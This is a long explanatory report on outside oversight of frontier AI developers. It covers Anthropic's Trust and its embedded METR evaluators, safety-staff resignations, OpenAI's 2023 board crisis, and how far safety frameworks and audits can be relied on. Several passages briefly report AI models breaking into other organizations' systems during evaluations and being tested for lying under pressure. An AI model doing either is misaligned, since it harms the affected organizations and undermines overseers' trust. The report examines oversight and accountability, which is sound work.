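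Two months later Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews and a right to regular briefings. The trustees may have asked for these powers after seeing how little say they had in February, or management may have offered them to answer critics. The Trust also contributes closing remarks to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish the report annually, which would give the Trust a regular chance to speak in public.

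The Trust was probably the only body outside Anthropic's management and board that could have stopped the rewrite. If it controlled enough board seats, it could have threatened to replace directors who voted for the change. That would have been a drastic response to a policy revision, and the trustees would have had to believe the old promise was worth fighting the company over. METR and the other reviewers had no say in the policy. Anthropic's employees could have resigned or protested, but the policy gave them no vote.

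### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and committed his own to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that its first partner in embedded evaluation would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which would test Anthropic's models and safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, but it is an odd choice for a watchdog because it makes money by helping them adopt it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic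 pays for the evaluation and admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

Agreeing on terms with others was harder. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

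The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees were working in its offices, with company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they generally can't see model architecture either, because they may work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will usually share it when the stakes justify it. The team can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

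Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly call a cut excessive without revealing what was in it. These terms are tighter than those for the August to October investigation, which was a separate project. The arrangements differ enough that "outside review at Anthropic" can mean several things:

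| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | What Anthropic can keep from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory review of a risk report | The full report, except for legally necessary cuts | Confidential information |
| METR's August–October investigation | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team | About what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance |
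| First-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio | What they need for a narrow investigation | The whole assessment, because they need approval to publish |

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. If Anthropic dislikes the result, it can refuse to let SecureBio publish. Anthropic would not have this power in a compulsory review, but it hasn't concluded that a compulsory review is due. It said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR.

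Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, while METR was chosen by Anthropic and can only publish. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said he hoped to formalize Anthropic's voluntary steps over time.

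By December, Anthropic's evaluators had close to the access the company had promised, while OpenAI's four assessors had narrower access for particular projects. Both programs were only weeks old, so it is too soon to know whether either company will accept a finding that threatens a launch.

### Whether review makes up for the lost promise

The best argument for the trade is that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate, and it could amend the policy when the answer became inconvenient. Few outsiders had the information to challenge it. METR now has that information, and its November estimate gave critics a specific number to compare with a specific line in the policy, a kind of challenge they could not have made under the old arrangements.

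But METR's review can only show that Anthropic has reached a dangerous point. The old promise also set out what Anthropic had to do next. If METR had published the same figures under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that it had the required safeguards, stop, or openly break its promise. Now it can agree with much of what METR found and carry on without breaking any promise. The reviews therefore don't make up for the change, although they would have made the old promise far more useful.

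Amodei disagrees that the world needs a binding pause. He wrote in November that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays some of his examples, which include delaying a model called Mythos and using very strict filters against biological weapons. These may be real sacrifices, and they count in the company's favor. But management chose to make them, whereas the old policy was meant to bind the company even if management changed its mind.

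Anthropic had to consult the Trust about policy changes, but METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report only after the model was on sale. The embedded team may do better because it can see models during training. Anthropic has made some concessions by revising its reports and letting METR publish an awkward finding, but no outside reviewer is known to have delayed or stopped one of its models.

The review practice has lasted more than a year and has grown. It depends on a policy that Anthropic changed five times between February and July 2026, and the company's board could remove the review duties in the next version after consulting the Trust.

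## What resignations and dismissals achieve

Outsiders who can't stop a company can resign, or the company can dismiss them. Their exit may reverse the disputed decision, as when Axon paused its Taser drone after nine of its advisers resigned. It may also inform the public or a regulator. And it changes who advises the company afterwards, because the people who objected are gone. An exit can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another. Axon paused the drone, but the council that replaced the advisers has told the public almost nothing.

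An adviser who resigns chooses when to leave and what reasons to give, but in a dismissal the company decides both, as Google did when it closed its 2019 council. If the dismissed person disputes the company's reasons, as Ryan Beiermeister disputes OpenAI's, outsiders hear two accounts and usually can't check either.

### Whether to resign or stay

The best argument for staying is that an adviser who resigns won't be on the board to object to the next decision. The people most willing to resign are also likely to be the most willing to object, so a board that loses them becomes easier to ignore. Most members of OpenAI's well-being council apparently stayed after objecting to the company's plan to allow erotic chats, and OpenAI put the plan on hold about two months later. Nobody can show that their staying led to the pause, but those who stayed can still object if OpenAI revives the plan.

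The best reason to resign is that the company benefits from an adviser's name whether or not it listens. An adviser who loses an important argument and stays silent is still vouching for the company. If nobody ever resigns, executives also learn that they can reject advice without consequences. Axon's advisers got the drone paused only by resigning.

Staying can also change a person's judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that he had probably made a positive difference there but should have left sooner. He warned that the majority view and people's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. Employees are more exposed to this influence than advisers who visit a few times a year, but it may also affect advisers who value their access.

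On balance, staying makes most sense for someone with a power that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, such as a vote or a right to publish. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have both, so they would give up much more by leaving than an adviser whom the company consults late and binds to secrecy. Resigning is more likely to work if several people do it together, over one decision that the company can still reverse.

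### What happens after company directors leave

Too few people have resigned from AI ethics boards for a statistical study. The closest large body of evidence is on independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for the company. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 firms from 1999 to 2010, and its sample includes 7,154 departures.

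Many directors leave because they have reached retirement age, so the researchers first identified the surprising departures. They used a model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, other jobs and attendance. A fuller version of the model added the firm's recent performance, to allow for directors the firm had pushed out over bad results. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director had more than a 75% chance of staying. About 30% of departures met this test.

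Firms did worse in the year after a surprise departure:

| Event in the next 12 months | Average rate in the sample | Increase linked to a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of past accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Class action alleging securities fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme one-month fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors received badly | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points |

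After adjustment for standard risk factors, shares of firms that unexpectedly lost an independent director returned roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less each month than shares of firms that had lost none. Operating income also fell more than at similar firms, by about 0.7% of assets. Expected departures showed no such pattern.

A director's surprise departure is therefore a real but weak warning. It raises the chance of at least one of these bad events within the year from about 19% to about 22%, so most firms with such a departure will have none of them.

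Investors react quickly to some directors' departures. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 361 departures that firms announced when they had no other important news, excluding the financial crisis. Share prices fell by 0.4% to 0.7% around the surprise departures, although one of the four calculations was not statistically significant. Only two of the directors who left unexpectedly in this group cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments.

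Trouble may follow a director's departure because the firm makes worse decisions without a good director, or because the director saw trouble coming and left to protect their reputation or avoid the extra work. To test this, researchers studied the deaths of 124 independent directors. A death isn't a response to coming trouble, so if losing a director causes the damage, firms should also do worse after a death. The researchers found no significant decline in operating performance after deaths and no significant rise in bad events overall, and concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble.

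That is the more likely explanation, but with only 124 deaths and events this rare, the study could have missed a real effect. It did find some sign that losing a director does harm when the outcome tested was an extreme fall in the share price. Too few directors said they were resigning in protest for the study to show whether doing so improves a company.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues also describe smaller studies that fit their explanation. Yermack found higher turnover among directors of Fortune 500 firms with poor share returns between 1994 and 1996. Brown and Maloney found that independent directors were more likely to leave before bad acquisitions. Dewally and Peck studied 52 public resignations by directors and found that younger directors with active careers were more likely to resign publicly at poorly performing firms.

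The incentive to leave early is a problem for anyone who relies on independent directors. *The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010), an earlier version of the main study, called it their "dark side". That version used an older and larger sample of 10,513 firms, from 1989 to 2004, according to Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010). Executives who resign from the board will probably lose their jobs too, so they have a reason to stay and fix the problem, while outside directors who stay may only damage their reputations. The researchers suggest giving directors more to lose if they quit before bad news.

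These findings apply only loosely to advisers. Advisers usually can't demand information from the company as directors can, so their departure is weaker evidence of hidden trouble. They also have less to lose by leaving, since many earn little or nothing from the role and a public protest may improve their reputation. US rules have required listed companies to report directors' departures promptly since 2004, but no such rule covers advisory boards, so two names could disappear from OpenAI's well-being council web page without explanation.

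### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which no outside adviser has the power to do. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details. They clearly had the legal authority to do so, because OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business and the nonprofit's board answered to no shareholders.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, responded to the decision by offering Altman a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. If they had gone, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with hardly anyone left to run it. Altman was back within five days. Three directors who focused on the long-term dangers of AI lost their seats, as Goldman recounts.

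OpenAI's directors could remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. They also gave the staff very little reason to accept his removal. If they had pointed to a specific danger or lie, some employees and investors might have sided with them, though Altman was popular and many might have left anyway. An outside board with binding power would face the same problem if it blocked a product that the company's engineers and investors wanted.

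The board's power to dismiss Altman still had some effect. One of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept his seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. But the board lost most of the directors willing to act against him. Kokotajlo told Goldman that after this "there was no turning back", although he acknowledged he had not seen what happened behind the scenes.

In 2018, Google's employees forced management to back down over military drones, and OpenAI's staff later got their chief executive reinstated. Both groups were skilled workers whom their company couldn't easily replace. Outsiders who want to stop a company are in a much stronger position if some such workers agree with them.

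### Safety staff who leave

Compared with outside advisers, employees who resign over safety usually know more about the company's work, and the company loses their labor as well as their good opinion. But they also risk a salary and often valuable shares, and companies don't cite them as independent oversight.

In 2024 OpenAI lost many of the people who worked on keeping very advanced AI under control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's team on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote when he left in May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and let some of the remaining researchers do similar work elsewhere in the company. It also created its Safety and Security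 Committee in May. The departures may have contributed to the committee's creation, but there is no public record of why OpenAI set it up.

Two safety researchers resigned publicly in February 2026, and Scripps News reported their reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward the company for making users more dependent on the chatbot. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organization's values governed its actions. There is no public sign that either company changed a decision because of the resignations. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models, but no public evidence connects that change to Sharma's departure.

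### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that he had quit and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

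*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's post had drawn 6.1 million views, and Sharma's roughly one million in 48 hours. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 90 million in a day and later reached 171 million. That is about 28 times Leike's total, though the ratio is rough because the counts cover different periods and one person can view a post more than once. Coxon still clearly reached a much larger audience.

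The size of that audience is not evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg points out that the public had already turned against AI data centers, and that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. This effect can help a false warning as easily as a true one. Coxon had also prepared the post with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, and well-connected AI safety researchers spread it quickly.

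Coxon revealed no company secrets and rejects the label "whistleblower", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. By his own account, he said publicly what AI researchers were saying in private. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This helps answer critics who dismiss such warnings as marketing. A stronger objection came from Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, because Coxon had not specialized in AI risk.

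The most useful new information came from someone who had stayed. Coxon's resignation gave Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, an occasion to say publicly that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, and he was in a good position to know. He also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but that is a personal judgment that outsiders can't check.

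Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company is the corporate decision most likely to have resulted from Coxon's resignation. Dario Amodei made the promise four days after Coxon's post, and has said that he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees.

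However, Anthropic and OpenAI were already under pressure before Coxon left. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, their models had already broken into other organizations' systems, and the companies had paused some evaluations. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture ten days after Coxon's post, but companies rarely arrange such a large partnership that quickly, so the talks had probably begun earlier. Coxon may have influenced when Amodei spoke and how firmly, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic would have refused outside evaluators if Coxon had stayed.

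### Chloé Bakalar and David Robinson leave OpenAI

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026. She worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI didn't plan to replace her directly. A spokesperson said that ethics was not the job of one person or team and that several research teams worked on it.

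Neither Bakalar nor OpenAI has publicly given a reason for her departure, so there is no basis for calling it a protest. The same caution applies to two senior colleagues who left around the same time. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* connects the departure of Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, to a reorganization. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, said he had no single reason for leaving.

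OpenAI's decision not to replace Bakalar directly is the only company decision clearly connected to her exit. OpenAI may be right that ethics works better when every team is responsible for it. But outsiders can no longer ask one person what advice the company received, and a team under pressure to finish a model may find it easy to leave ethics to another team.

Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic*. According to Business Today, he argued that OpenAI's fast-moving culture made failures more likely and that "the time for trial and error is over". He wanted safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. Since September, OpenAI has proposed safety documents based on those industries' practices, but there is no public evidence that Robinson's resignation influenced the proposal.

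A complaint about culture is hard to turn into a specific change. Axon's advisers objected to a single project, so everyone could see whether the company paused it. Robinson thought the problem went deeper than specific rules or laws. He may be right, but OpenAI could agree with much of his article without changing any of its plans, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its culture had improved.

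### What people can say after they leave

People who resign or are dismissed can say that they disagree with the company, but confidentiality agreements often stop them from publishing the evidence they saw there. The same limit applied to Axon's former advisers. Without the evidence, readers have to judge the critics' credibility instead of the facts, and the company can answer that the critics left out important context.

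A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it can forbid criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. It also makes silence hard to interpret, because someone who leaves without complaint may be content, want privacy or have signed away the right to object. If the agreement is secret, outsiders won't know that the last explanation is possible.

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to accept a lifelong ban on criticizing the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the ban. This is a much clearer case of departing staff helping to change a company's conduct than any of the 2026 resignations. However, it also took press coverage, and the change concerned the terms of leaving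 rather than the safety of a model.

US law protects outside advisers less than employees. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. The law doesn't protect advisers who aren't employees, or anyone who goes to the newspapers instead.

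The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader. It covers self-employed people, volunteers and non-executive board members who learn of wrongdoing through their work, so it probably protects many advisers. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

US trade secrets law offers advisers a narrower protection. Anyone may give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under that law, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An adviser could use this to take documents to a regulator. But the protection may not apply when a company ignores its advisers or abandons a voluntary safety commitment, because neither is necessarily illegal.

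## Safety frameworks that cite external review: how far the claim can be relied on

People who leave an AI company usually can't publish evidence they saw there, so much of what the public knows about outside scrutiny comes from the company's own documents. A safety framework may promise that outsiders will examine new models, and a system card may report that they did. "External review" can mean a ten-day test or months of work inside the company, so readers need to know which kind took place before they rely on the claim.

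### What the frameworks promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, promises very little external review. The company plans to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". When a model gets close to a dangerous capability level, the company will assess it with "internal and external experts as needed". An internal governance function then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind could keep these promises and still release a model without involving outsiders, if no law required them and it judged that it didn't need any. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the new version an improvement overall but criticizes its "limited external accountability".

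In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, Meta promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate." It is firmer about government officials, whose help it considers necessary for assessing certain catastrophic risks. It also promises to publish a report with each major release that includes the time spent on testing and the access outside evaluators had, so readers should be able to see if Meta gave them little access.

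In the same revision, Meta weakened its response to models at the "critical" threshold, the most dangerous level, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Anthropic made a similar trade-off in 2026, when it let outsiders see more but also gave itself more freedom to continue development.

xAI has removed most of what it used to write about outsiders. The framework that xAI (2025) published in December had a heading for "third-party review", but the list beneath it covered benchmark results, an employee survey and other information the company might publish. xAI added only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions. It also described working with governments, nonprofits and testing firms to find the steps at which a model could most help an attacker. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) still looks for those steps but no longer mentions the partners. It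 does cite SOC 2 evaluations, a standard kind of outside check on information security. xAI may still use outside testers for its models, but it no longer tells readers to expect them.

The table compares these promises with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and date of framework | Outside review of models | Timing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Where required or appropriate" | Not fixed | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
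| Meta, April 2026 | "Where appropriate" | Mostly before release | Public report on each major release, including outsiders' access |
| xAI, June 2026 | No promise | None | No promise |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will arrange it if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | Before release | Scope of testing for major releases |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Will arrange it for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model, and otherwise "work toward" it | Possibly after release | Reviewers' comments, without confidential information |

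None of the five developers promises to wait for an outside reviewer's agreement before releasing a model. Citing outside review also no longer shows that a company is doing more than it has to, because California requires large developers to describe third-party involvement in their risk assessments, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

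### Studies that grade the companies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks could have scored 52%. Most companies had not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

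That study graded promises, so a company could raise its score by writing a stricter framework without following it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. The researchers looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

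A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, though the company may still have acted. Companies have a decent reason not to publish details of their security, so the score reflects both openness and good conduct, and readers can't separate the two.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its planning against existential risks. These grades depend heavily on who is on the panel and how strict they are. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, though that doesn't make the panel's judgments wrong.

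Readers can't learn much about outside review from the overall scores, because each score combines it with many other subjects. The scores are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all revised their frameworks after these studies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers, has the same problem because it uses Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite.

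### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies sometimes release a model before the document that is supposed to describe its testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. In 2023 the company had promised the White House it would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations.

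Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available (TechCrunch, *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). This answer would be reasonable for a small trial with selected testers, but it is less convincing for a model that members of the public could already use, because calling a release experimental doesn't make misuse less harmful.

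About three weeks after the launch, Google published a short model card. Critics complained that it contained few details and did not mention Google's own Frontier Safety Framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google told *Time* that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Readers then knew that outsiders had been involved, but they had needed that information in March.

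Later releases look better. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it named several outside testers, including the British institute and Apollo Research, and published a separate report under its safety framework that month. In April 2026 Meta presented a safety report for its Muse Spark model together with its new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 has the same date as the model's launch.

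These companies could be late again without clearly breaking a rule. Meta, for instance, promises its reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and it could argue that three weeks is timely. A promise to publish by the day of release would be much easier to check.

### Six questions about a claim of external review

A prompt report may still leave out what a reader needs to judge the outside work. Six questions cover most of it:

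1. Who chose and paid the reviewer?
2. What access and time did the reviewer have?
3. What was in scope?
4. Who controlled publication?
5. What did the reviewer conclude, in its own words?
6. What happened where the reviewer and the company disagreed?

Readers probably misunderstand the scope of an external review more often than any other part of it. A reviewer can do excellent work on one danger while readers assume it examined them all. DeepMind's health reviewers, for example, could not examine the hospital that had handed over the patient records.

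xAI's December 2025 framework shows what happens when a company answers almost none of the questions. The company cited "independent third-party assessments" showing that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional. On that basis, xAI relied on its most basic safeguard against cyberattacks, training its models to refuse requests that showed clear criminal intent. The outside work was therefore important to its safety argument, but xAI did not name the assessors or link to a report.

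Six months later xAI wrote that frontier models could already provide meaningful help with such attacks, and described additional filters and monitoring. Models may have improved in the meantime, or the earlier assessment may have missed something. Outsiders can't tell without knowing who did the assessment, when, and how.

### The questions applied to Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, ten days after Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic told customers in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, had tested the model before release. METR's published summary of its part in the testing answers several of the six questions.

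METR worked under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose, but, like OpenAI's testers, it had some reason to want to be invited back.

METR tested the model's capabilities through an API, which let it send the model tasks and see the outputs. It had access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR (2026) described the evaluation as preliminary. Ten days is long enough to learn a good deal about a model's performance on five tasks, but it is a short time to look for unexpected problems.

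METR's review was narrow. It examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and it did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developer intends.

METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which Anthropic included in the system card. This is better than leaving the company to paraphrase the findings. However, METR didn't say in its note on independence whether Anthropic changed anything, so readers can't tell from the note whether the two disagreed about the draft. After its 2025 review of OpenAI's open-weight models, by contrast, METR disclosed a cut that OpenAI had requested.

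It matters whether a claim is in the reviewer's words or the company's. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development, and added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". Results can be consistent with a conclusion without giving it much support. A model's poor performance on five research tasks would be consistent with AI not having accelerated Anthropic's work at all, but also with research being 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had used nearly the same phrase about METR's testing in the system card for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

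METR's wider investigation, published in November, put the acceleration at about a doubling, which shows how much the access can matter. The estimate was uncertain and covered a slightly later period, so it doesn't prove that the September card was wrong. But anyone who read "consistent with" as proof that Anthropic was nowhere near a doubling would have been too confident.

Outside testing also covered only one of the four main risk findings, going by the evidence that Anthropic cited for them in the executive summary:

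| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | No sustained doubling of pace caused by AI | Internal measures and outside testing |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Capabilities relevant to known weapons, but not to novel ones | Anthropic's evaluations |
| Cyberattacks | No sign of novel offensive capabilities | Anthropic's evaluations |
| Misalignment | Low risk of catastrophic harm | Anthropic's August risk report |

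Frontier Design may have tested some of the other subjects, but Anthropic did not credit it for these conclusions in the summary, so readers mostly have to rely on the company's word for them.

The conclusion about biological weapons most needs an outside check. Anthropic reached it partly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had also judged to fall short of the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in the original Mythos 5's card that the same judgment about that model was "much less clear" than for previous models. If Anthropic was wrong about the Mythos models, it could repeat the mistake by using one as the comparison. SecureBio's review of the August risk report could help if Anthropic allows its publication.

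There is also reason for some caution about Anthropic's assessment of misalignment. Earlier in September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. METR's test of Opus 5.5 did not cover alignment, so it could not reduce that uncertainty.

A finding that rests on the company's word can still be useful. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that in one set of tests, run without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared. A company has little reason to invent such an unfavorable result. Its reassuring findings need more support because they help it justify a release.

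### Proposals for stronger assurance

An audit could answer the six questions in a standard way, so that readers wouldn't have to work them out for every model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a modest version of this, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The paper sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who does the review, what evidence they see, how much becomes public and what happens to the findings. Anthropic's yearly procedural check is a review of this kind.

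*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors would examine a system for a limited period. At the highest, they would check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. The lowest level is meant as a starting point, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. With levels like these, a company that had commissioned a short test would find it harder to let readers assume the review was more thorough.

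A compliance audit needs a rule that a company can clearly break. An auditor who asked whether Google DeepMind had involved outsiders "where appropriate" could hardly ever find a breach. Meta has a rule that is easier to audit. In one of its cybersecurity tests, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once reaches 75% in any category, Meta must provisionally rate the model "high" risk and delay the planned deployment until it has run harder tests.

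That rule is stricter than it may sound, because a model that fails most of the time can still reach the threshold. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 13% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75%. An auditor with access to the model could repeat the test to check Meta's rating.

But an audit can certify that a company followed a bad rule. In December 2025 xAI required its models to have a "dishonesty rate" below 50% on a test of whether they lie under pressure. If a model had lied in 49% of cases, an auditor would still have had to report that xAI had complied. The June 2026 framework no longer gives a figure, which makes compliance harder to judge. These audits give companies a perverse incentive to keep their promises vague, because auditors are then less likely to catch them breaking one.

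Companies can reasonably object to the cost. The fees would be small compared with what the largest developers spend on training, but a small company might struggle to pay for a full audit. Time is a bigger problem for the leading developers. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about three weeks after Fable 5.1, and at that pace a review lasting several months could not be completed before every release. Auditors could examine a company's general practices once or twice a year and do shorter checks on each model, although a short check may miss a danger new to that model.

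Security is a more serious objection. Auditors may need to see unreleased models, security weaknesses or test results that would help someone build a weapon, and a leak could harm the public as well as the company. Homewood and colleagues think practices from other industries could reduce these risks but not remove them. Working on the company's premises, as METR's team at Anthropic does, makes leaks less likely but gives the company more influence over the conditions of the work. On balance, the danger of leaks is a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence and how much of it they publish, but not to keep it from all outsiders.

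The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used METR and SecureBio. SecureBio also helped xAI build the biology and chemistry test that xAI used to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. If SecureBio later audited that decision, it would partly be judging its own work. Because there are so few specialists, a risk that one organization overlooks could be missed at several companies, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the best people.

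An auditor without specialist expertise could check whether a company published its report on time, whether the right executive approved the release, and whether outside testers had the access the company claimed. These checks wouldn't show that a model was safe, but they would have caught the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card within a day.

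## When the law requires outside review

Even a simple check, such as whether a company published its safety report on time, depends on the company's consent unless a law requires it. A legal duty can add four things to a voluntary review:

- a fixed trigger, so that the review happens at a time the company doesn't choose
- a right for the reviewer to see the evidence
- a penalty for false statements by the company
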